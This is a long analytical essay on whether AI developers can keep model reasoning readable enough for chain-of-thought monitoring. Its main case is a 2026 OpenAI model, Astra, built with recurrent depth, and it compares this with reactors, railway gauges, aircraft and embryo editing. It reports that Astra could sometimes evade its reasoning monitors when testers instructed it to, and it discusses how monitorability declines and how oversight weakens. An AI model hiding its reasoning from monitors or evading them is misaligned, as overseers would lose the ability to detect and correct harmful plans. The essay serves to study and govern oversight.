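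Performance standards have the opposite weakness, because developers can train for the test. Suppose a monitor has to catch at least 90 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour, but would catch only 85 percent of such cases in the long run. The model would pass by luck about 10 percent of the time. If a developer tested five versions of the model, each with the same true rate, on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about 41 percent. With 1,000 cases, luck would hardly matter, but a developer could still train a model to reason openly in situations that resemble the test. The regulator would need to keep the cases secret, replace them often and limit the number of attempts.

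A compromise would be to treat readable reasoning as an approved way of meeting a performance standard. A developer that used a conventional transformer and didn't train the model's chain of thought to look good would only have to pass a short test. One that used latent reasoning would have to provide much more evidence that overseers could monitor its model equally well. Building codes often work like this, listing approved constructions and requiring a longer approval process for anything else.

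That would give readable reasoning roughly the advantage that an amended certificate gives an old aircraft design. Rival methods would remain legal, but developers would have to spend more time and money getting them approved. If the extra evidence took three months to produce, a method that saved only one month of ordinary progress would not be worth using, but one that saved eleven months still would. The regulator would have to require the evidence before developers used the model internally, because otherwise they could gain those months before seeking approval.

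## A test case: keeping AI reasoning readable, 2025 to 2026

No law gave readable reasoning an advantage of that kind in 2025 or 2026, so its survival depended on developers' choices. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the closest thing so far to a test of those choices. The test is imperfect because OpenAI seems to have changed the model's design only a little and has published few details.

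### What researchers asked for in 2025

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper on readable reasoning in July 2025. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with researchers from universities, nonprofits and the UK government. None listed an affiliation with xAI or a Chinese developer.

The paper gave two reasons why people can often learn something from a model's reasoning. Some tasks need so many consecutive steps that a transformer can't finish them without writing down intermediate results. On easier tasks, a model may write down its reasoning merely because it tends to, and the next round of training could remove that tendency. The first reason therefore gives overseers more protection, but it applies only to tasks that are too long for the model to do silently, and the paper warned that there would be fewer of these as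 models improved.

The paper described several ways a developer could lose readable reasoning. Scaling up reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive could make it reflect less of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding attractive final answers might have a similar effect, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. The developer could also adopt an architecture that reasons in internal numbers, but the other routes require no new architecture.

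The authors asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. They also wanted developers to weigh the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer with a new architecture that lacked readable reasoning might consider whether to go ahead. If it released the model, it would record its decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

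None of this was binding. The authors spoke for themselves, not necessarily for their employers, and set no minimum score or penalty. They also did not ask for lock-in. They thought a developer might be right to give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment, and warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods.

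OpenAI did some of what the paper recommended. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests and reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

### What recurrent depth saves

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible.

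Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computing for each token as 44 different layers would, and as much memory for the earlier text. But the model stores only half as many parameters for those layers, so it fits on less hardware.

Looping can also reduce total computation by shortening the written reasoning. Suppose a model with 22 layers writes 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, for a total of 66,000 layer runs. Using each layer twice takes 44 runs per token, but if the model then needs only 1,000 tokens, the total falls to 44,000, a third less. Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, so OpenAI had good reason to want such savings.

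Shortening the written reasoning to save tokens makes the developer money, but it also reduces oversight by removing text that a monitor could have read. Saving memory does not shorten the reasoning.

Developers also have engineering reasons to use looping sparingly. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. They also got better results by training a looped model from scratch than by converting an existing transformer, so the low-compute conversions that McLeish and colleagues demonstrated may not always be the best way to get recurrent depth.

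### How much Astra can do between words

Astra still writes out some of its reasoning, although some early accounts suggested that it might do all of it internally. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the dispute, quotes The Information as reporting that the design would make some or even all of a model's reasoning invisible. Raschka points out that Astra is still a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought, and OpenAI tested its monitorability by having monitors read that text.

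Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied to the report on 2 September. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) gives his statement in Chinese translation. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's best models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

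Depth here means the number of layers that the computation for one token passes through in sequence, counting repeats. Depth limits how far a model can think before it has to write something down (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, but suppose it had 100 layers and a task needs 20,000 consecutive layer steps. GPT-4 would have to write at least 20,000 / 100 = 200 tokens, and a model twice as deep at least 100. A model that could pass its internal numbers from each token to the next might not have to write anything informative. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to GPT-4 than to that kind of model.

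The figure leaves much unresolved. Twice the depth doubles the length of the tasks that a model could in principle do without writing out its reasoning, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The figure also doesn't show whether Astra loops, because, as Raschka notes, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit it too. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's statement. But Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses it.

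### Astra was harder to monitor

OpenAI's system card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions also did worse than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid its reasoning monitors when testers told it to, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

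OpenAI didn't think recurrent depth was the main cause. In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki gave three others:

- **Mixed purposes.** Models now reason while talking to people, working with other AI systems and using tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, and it is hard to do this without also putting pressure on the reasoning.
- **Self-control.** Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
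- **Silent ability.** Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

All three could happen in an ordinary transformer. Raschka also rejects the idea that looping made Astra's reasoning shorter and harder to monitor. In 机器之心's account of his argument, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that this made Sol less interpretable.

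This probably explains much of the change in length, but it can't easily explain all of the fall in monitorability. If Astra had only been writing less, monitors should have done about as well as before on text of the same length, but at most lengths they did worse.

There is also some evidence of an unusually large jump in the ability to reason without writing the steps down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, found that Astra was by far the best of OpenAI's models at mathematics without written reasoning. Looping should help with this, but so should better pretraining. AISI also warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result.

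So the public evidence doesn't settle how much of the decline came from the architecture. OpenAI could find out by training two models that are identical except that only one uses looping, then comparing how well monitors do on each. That would be expensive at Astra's size, but a smaller pair would be informative.

### The November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how far it can shape its written reasoning when instructed (its controllability).

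Both quantities measure conditions that monitoring depends on, but neither measures monitorability directly. A model that can solve hard problems silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything. But if a model doesn't need text for a task, the overseer can rely only on its tendency to write its reasoning down, and that tendency is less dependable if the model can also control what it writes.

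| What the developer changes | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without text |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without text |
| More reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI concluded that its models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as it scales up to more intelligent systems. Pachocki was a senior author, so this isn't an independent check on his September claims, but the result was inconvenient for a company that relies on this kind of monitoring. The second row also qualifies his defence of Astra, because architecture can matter even if the small amount of looping OpenAI describes had little effect.

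The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March, OpenAI's work on controllability had found that more reinforcement learning was associated with less control over the reasoning. The later finding is that it can increase control, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards. If so, developers might be able to avoid some of the damage without giving up reinforcement learning.

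Pretraining looks harder to get around. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. One likely reason is that people often write down a conclusion without the working. To predict such text well, a model has to do some of the working internally.

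This can happen without any extra layers. Imagine that a model needs a certain number of layers for each step of reasoning, and that better pretraining reduces that number. With invented figures, it could do this many steps before writing a token:

| | 100 layers deep | 200 layers deep |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers for each step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| 5 layers for each step, after better pretraining | 20 steps | 40 steps |

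A ban on deeper models would keep every developer in the left-hand column, but the number of silent steps would still rise from 5 to 20 without anyone breaking the rule. The ban would still help by preventing a further doubling to 40.

Perplexity is also one of the measures OpenAI wants to use for its capability thresholds. If draganover is right, a limit on perplexity would also slow the growth of silent reasoning by holding back the models' general ability, which is a far greater sacrifice for developers than giving up loops.

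### The UK institute's trend report

In May 2026, AISI predicted in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that oversight would get harder, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. The institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable as it tested new models. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

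Because AISI doesn't sell models, its findings are better evidence of a general decline than anything a developer publishes about itself. It has tested Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, so Astra's design is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The findings don't show that scaling is the cause in every case, since developers also change their data, rewards and architectures from one model to the next.

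Oversight can decline less than the readability of a model's reasoning, because monitors can use other evidence too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. A monitor can detect that a model has deleted a file even if the model never wrote about its plan. It is harder to tell from actions alone whether a model deliberately did badly on a test, or to learn of a plan before the model starts to carry it out.

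If Anwar and colleagues' method of restoring monitorability works at the frontier, developers could also offset part of what scaling takes away.

### A red line, a standard or a substitute

Several people who co-wrote the 2025 paper were on different sides in September. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

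The 2025 paper set no such line. It let developers decide whether to use an architecture that reduced monitorability, provided that they considered the loss and were open about it. By that standard, OpenAI did fairly well. It ran tests, published an unfavourable result and, by its own account, limited the change. It was less open about the architecture, which the public first heard about from a leak.

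Many critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Several of the experts in Kahn's article didn't think looping had necessarily made Astra's reasoning much harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Hashim describes a view that developers should never trade any monitorability for performance, because doing it once weakens the norm.

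A strict rule does prevent gradual increases better than a promise to be moderate. If each generation of models were twice as deep as the last, depth would increase 32-fold over five generations, yet every developer could say that it had stayed within a factor of two. Pachocki's comparison avoids this problem because it uses GPT-4 as a fixed baseline, but he was describing OpenAI's present models, not setting a limit on future ones.

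Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, called for an industry standard, not only restraint by one company. This fits the two-developer game, in which a company's willingness to stay with readable reasoning depends on what it expects its rival to do. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, has also treated latent reasoning as a threat. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), he said "we got lucky" that models reason in natural language, and recommended that developers use measures of monitorability in their training and deployment decisions. That would give developers more room than a ban on particular architectures.

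The same game gives some basis for Pachocki's concern about confused reporting. In the version where each developer prefers to match the other, staying is worth more than leaving only if a developer puts the rival's chance of staying above two thirds. At 90 percent, staying is worth 9.5 units and leaving 8.8. If an alarming story cuts the estimate to 50 percent, staying is worth 7.5 and leaving 8, so the developer leaves even if the story was exaggerated. Prompt, detailed disclosure by OpenAI would have been a better remedy than asking journalists to be careful, because competitors could then have judged the change for themselves.

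Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, disagreed with those who wanted to defend the norm. He considered readable reasoning too fragile to rely on, and the November and December findings give this view some support. His view implies that effort would be better spent on other methods of oversight than on an agreement to preserve readable reasoning.

Readable reasoning is still useful for now, even though it is fragile. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that OpenAI and outside evaluators had relied on models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident. Other methods, such as monitors that examine a model's internal numbers, are not yet ready to replace readable reasoning. Keeping it for two more years could be worth a modest loss of efficiency if researchers used the time to develop the other methods, but not if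 the commitment made everyone feel safe enough to neglect them.

### What limited the change

No public evidence suggests that the cost of retraining, new chips or new software was a major obstacle for OpenAI. It kept the transformer and could change its depth when training a new model anyway. In this respect, the case supports the claim that AI has weak lock-in.

It is weaker evidence that developers will abandon readable reasoning when they can. Astra still writes its reasoning down, and OpenAI says it held back on looping to keep that reasoning readable. Three things might explain this restraint.

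Public criticism can explain only part of it. The story broke about two days before the release, too late to affect Astra's design. OpenAI may have expected criticism, since several of its senior staff had signed the 2025 paper. The reaction is more likely to influence OpenAI's next models, and those of competitors who saw how quickly a leak about architecture became a scandal.

OpenAI's own dependence on monitoring is a stronger candidate. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the reasoning from customers mainly to reduce the pressure to make the text look good. According to OpenAI's November study, monitorability is also central to its safety cases. A company that relied this heavily on readable reasoning would have to replace it before abandoning it, and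 the five premises leave out this kind of barrier to switching.

The remaining explanation is that more looping wasn't worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes for reasons unrelated to safety, and OpenAI may have met similar limits. An outsider can't tell these motives apart while they all lead to the same design. They would be easier to distinguish if someone found a way to make ten passes much more worthwhile than two.

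### Keeping the paradigm without its safety property

The developments of 2026 suggest that AI reasoning can stay readable while becoming less useful for oversight. Even if every frontier developer kept building conventional transformers that write a chain of thought before answering, monitors could learn less from the reasoning of each new generation. The paradigm would then be locked in even as the oversight that justified choosing it was disappearing.

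The reactor, railway and aircraft examples contain little like this. A railway doesn't lose the benefit of a shared gauge when its locomotives become more powerful. The 737's handling did change while Boeing kept the basic design, but that was because Boeing had altered the aircraft. The benefit of readable reasoning may be lost through ordinary improvements to the model.

The decline could also weaken whatever keeps the paradigm in place. Suppose that monitoring the chain of thought is worth 5 units to a developer, and that switching to latent reasoning would gain 4 units but end the monitoring. The developer stays with readable text. If better pretraining halves what the monitors can catch, and the value of monitoring falls with it to 2.5, the developer switches, because it now gives up 2.5 units to gain the same 4.

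The value of monitoring could rise instead. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring. If OpenAI refuses to scale up a model it can't monitor, readability becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, and the company has a commercial reason to pay for training methods that restore it. This depends on OpenAI keeping to such a rule while competitors catch up.

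The effect of pretraining strengthens the case for a performance standard over a design standard. A ban on latent reasoning would remove only one cause of the decline in monitorability. If developers had to meet a minimum level of monitorability, they would also have to compensate for the effect of better pretraining, for example by training models to write more informative reasoning or by delaying scaling.

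draganover proposes a disclosure that could help with both. Every frontier developer would publish its base models' perplexity alongside their time horizon without a chain of thought, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete with no written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so. If models from different companies fell along a common line, everyone could see how fast silent reasoning was growing with scale. A model far above the line would suggest that its developer had changed something else, perhaps the architecture, and competitors could ask about it without having to wait for a leak.

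## Whether any precedent is a fair comparison

Reactors, railways and aircraft are famous partly for having lasted, so these examples alone can't show that a safer AI paradigm would be harder to maintain than any historical precedent.

Suppose people tried to keep 100 designs in place, half with strong lock-in and half with weak, and 40 of the strong group and 5 of the weak group lasted thirty years. Someone who studies only the 45 survivors will find that 40 had strong lock-in. A new technology with weak lock-in will then look almost unprecedented, even though half of the original designs also had weak lock-in.

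A fairer comparison would be a technology with cheap, openly published methods, many people able to use them, and little equipment tying those people to their present choice. Heritable human genome editing comes close. Scientists have been able to attempt it for about a decade, and nearly all have chosen not to.

### How embryo editing works

Genome editing changes the DNA of living cells. Doctors already use it to treat patients' blood or liver cells, and the patients' children don't normally inherit those changes. An edit made early enough in an embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

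The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) compares to the find-and-replace function in a word processor. It finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists can supply a correct sequence for it to copy. To edit an embryo, they can inject the tool into an egg along with the sperm during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that this might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

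The tool can cut in the wrong place, and the cell can repair the cut badly. Newer tools, base and prime editors, reduce these errors by avoiding cutting both strands. In one study of prime editing in ordinary body cells, unintended insertions and deletions fell below one in 500 edits. The Irish Times reported in June 2026 that a newer technique may make it possible to engineer embryos (*Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*).

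Better tools don't remove the problem of mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry a different edit from the rest. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful edit, scattered at random, and the clinic tests five, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

### The rule against pregnancies, and the man who broke it

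American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using edited ones to start a pregnancy. It wrote that any clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee also wanted this position reviewed regularly. Its chair, David Baltimore, said it had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

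Many countries had their own rules. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned heritable genome editing by legislation and four, including China, banned it by guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce. Nine had ambiguous rules, and one restricted the practice without banning it. A larger survey in 2020 found relevant policy documents in 96 of 106 countries, but according to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, these included codes and guidelines as well as laws.

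The United States restricts clinical use of embryo editing through its control of spending. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical study involving edited embryos. Nobody can lawfully start such a study without the FDA's permission, so the rider works as a ban, though Congress has to renew it every year.

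In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A Chinese court later convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that he and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

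Scientists agreed that he had acted wrongly but disagreed about what should happen next. A second summit opened in Hong Kong just after the news broke. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, its organising committee still considered clinical trials too risky but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others instead called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, while supporting laboratory research and treatments that patients' children would not inherit. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, criticised the proposal, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The rule against pregnancies remained in place despite this disagreement because both sides opposed clinical use for the time being.

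### Companies arrive

Three American start-ups began to test that rule in 2025. Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025) describes Preventive's $30 million as the largest known investment in the technology. The other two, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had closed by spring 2026, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) writes that the company aims to prove that the potential benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

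Origin has promised to work only in the United States and to follow its rules. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. US regulators haven't opened a way to clinical trials, and the only publicly known births from edited embryos are still those from He Jiankui's work.

People in the field disagree about how soon others could follow. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, said that a well-funded group abroad could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. That same year, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues against any use for at least ten years.

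### What has sustained the restraint

Hardly anyone needs embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. When both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting it. If they have three embryos, the chance that all three will have the disease is (1/4)^3, or about 1.6 percent. Otherwise a clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have it. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States.

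At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, twelve births a year would bring in $1.2 million. At that rate, it would take 25 years to match the money Preventive has raised. The market would be larger in countries where sickle cell disease is common, and larger still if editing could make children taller or smarter, which Berry considers editing's only real purpose. But intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much.

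Medical licensing also makes a breach difficult. A scientist who has edited an embryo still needs a fertility clinic, a doctor willing to implant it and patients who agree. The professionals involved could each lose a licence or a career, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him before his trial. Patents are a smaller obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes, but universities don't need a written licence for internal research.

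The evidence on public disapproval is mixed. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Disapproval of designer babies has probably made politicians reluctant to drop the American rider, but the survey isn't evidence that voters would insist on keeping it for serious diseases.

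Three-person IVF, a related treatment, suggests that rules in some countries aren't enough to stop a treatment with a larger market. It combines the parents' DNA with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from a donor's egg, and can reduce the risk of passing on some rare diseases. The United States prohibits it, but the news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Clinics promote it as a general fertility treatment, without good evidence, so their market isn't limited to the few families with those diseases.

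### How far the analogy with AI goes

Clinics can keep the rule against genome editing by carrying on with IVF and embryo testing, which already meet most of the medical need. AI developers, by contrast, can preserve readable reasoning only if they keep improving it and, each time they train a model, choose it over a rival that may be cheaper. Embryo testing is fertility medicine's closest equivalent to a safer AI paradigm, and it has kept its place because editing offers so few patients anything more.

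A breach by a frontier developer could also put pressure on all its rivals at once, whereas He Jiankui's breach put no commercial pressure on others to follow. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that stayed with readable reasoning lost 5 units when its rival abandoned it. A fertility clinic loses almost nothing when another clinic edits an embryo, because so few of its patients would want the service.

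If genetic enhancement worked, genome editing might become much more like competition between AI developers. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would use it reluctantly, because others were doing so or because society would treat an unedited child worse. The record of genome editing so far would then be a poor guide to whether restraint could last.

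Violations of the rule on embryos are also easier to define, because a pregnancy from an edited embryo has either begun or not. But developers can add recurrent depth a little at a time, and OpenAI defended Astra partly on the grounds that the change was small.

An edited child looks like any other, so secret embryo editing could go unnoticed, and the world learned of the first case largely because the scientist wanted credit for it. But a company selling embryo editing has to tell the parents what they are buying, while an AI developer can sell answers from a model with latent reasoning without disclosing the design, or use the model only internally.

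### The five cases side by side

In this table, "leaving" means abandoning the current choice. For genome editing, that means starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The "specific installed base" is the equipment, software and skills that would lose their value if somebody left.

| | Reactors | Railway gauge | Aircraft | Genome editing | AI paradigms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching cost** | Very high | Low per mile, high for a company acting alone | High | Low if careless, high if careful | Low to moderate |
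| **Specific installed base** | Plants, suppliers, operating experience | Track spacing and wheels, not roadbeds | Factories, suppliers, trained crews | Almost none | Mainly monitoring tools |
| **Openness** | Limited at first, then wider | Complete | Low | High, with some patents | High in universities, falling in companies |
| **Number of deciders** | A few officials, later dozens of utilities | Many companies | Two main manufacturers, many airlines | Many laboratories and clinics | Four to ten at the frontier |
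| **Certifying gate** | Yes | No | Yes | Closed in the US and many other countries | None for how a model reasons |
| **Reward for leaving** | Uncertain and slow | Small alone, large together | Moderate | Small so far | Uncertain, possibly very large |

The switching cost for genome editing depends on how much safety research a clinic thinks it owes its patients. Harrington's figure of a few thousand dollars covers a procedure that already works. Showing that it works could take many years and cost far more than $30 million. That expense deters careful companies most, and someone willing to skip the research, as He Jiankui was, can switch cheaply.

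Calling the gate "closed" also overstates the restriction. The American rider is stricter than aircraft certification, since no design can pass, but it has no force in a country that welcomes the clinics. The number of deciders is also debatable, because many laboratories can edit an embryo but far fewer have a clinic willing to implant one.

The reward for leaving the current training paradigm is the least certain entry for AI. If a developer spent $5 billion a year on training, the savings of 6.8 to 18 percent that SMELT estimated in its comparison of looped and standard transformers would be worth $340 million to $900 million a year. The savings of 50 to 90 percent that Kahn reported would be worth $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is about eleven times the largest known investment in embryo editing.

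Genome editing and AI both use little equipment that is tied to a single approach, and their methods are widely published. In either field, someone could abandon a shared approach quickly without great expense. Scientists have still kept to the rule on embryos for a decade, with one known breach, so a shared choice can hold even when lock-in is weak. But scientists have had little to gain from breaking the rule and have faced severe penalties, while AI developers who abandon readable reasoning may gain a lot and face light penalties.

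### A longer list of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, has looked for restraint in a much wider range of technologies. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists projects that governments and companies delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a weapon.

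Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is. People remember dangerous new weapons more readily than weapons that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when people abandoned it for other reasons. This second selection effect makes restraint look rarer than it was, just as studying only reactors, railways and aircraft makes AI's weak lock-in look more unusual than it is.

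Some of Maas's cases have other possible explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a cultural preference for petrol cars, which buyers saw as more masculine and better for touring. But petrol cars could also travel further without a long stop to recharge, which is an ordinary commercial advantage. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, another version of the essay, Maas describes the work as an initial primer and warns that many of the cases need more analysis.

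The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Nuclear-powered aircraft don't clearly qualify, since cost helped to end them. Heritable genome editing qualifies only weakly, because the medical market is so small. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. Nuclear power can therefore serve as an example of lock-in in the choice of which reactor to build, and of restraint in the choice of whether to build one at all.

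Maas doesn't think his list justifies much optimism about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long programme with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public found it repellent. He considers these features absent or weaker in AI. Latent reasoning clearly doesn't need such a long and uncertain programme, since a developer can run a model's layers twice, save some money and decide later whether to go further.

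### How little a handful of cases can prove

There has been one known breach in the eleven years since the 2015 summit. If breaches happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 400 years to one every two years. Both assumptions are doubtful, and other breaches may have gone undiscovered.

The table can't separate the causes either. Even if each of its six features were a yes or no, there would be 64 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. Genome editing differs from AI in both its gate and its reward, so it can't show whether either alone would be enough. Choosing genome editing because its restraint has held also repeats the original mistake of learning only from survivors, so the spread of three-person IVF deserves as much attention.

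A larger collection of precedents would help only if it included failed attempts to hold a technology back. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Even if all of them proved genuine, they could have come from 200 attempts or from 2,000, and the chances of keeping a safer AI paradigm would look very different depending on which.
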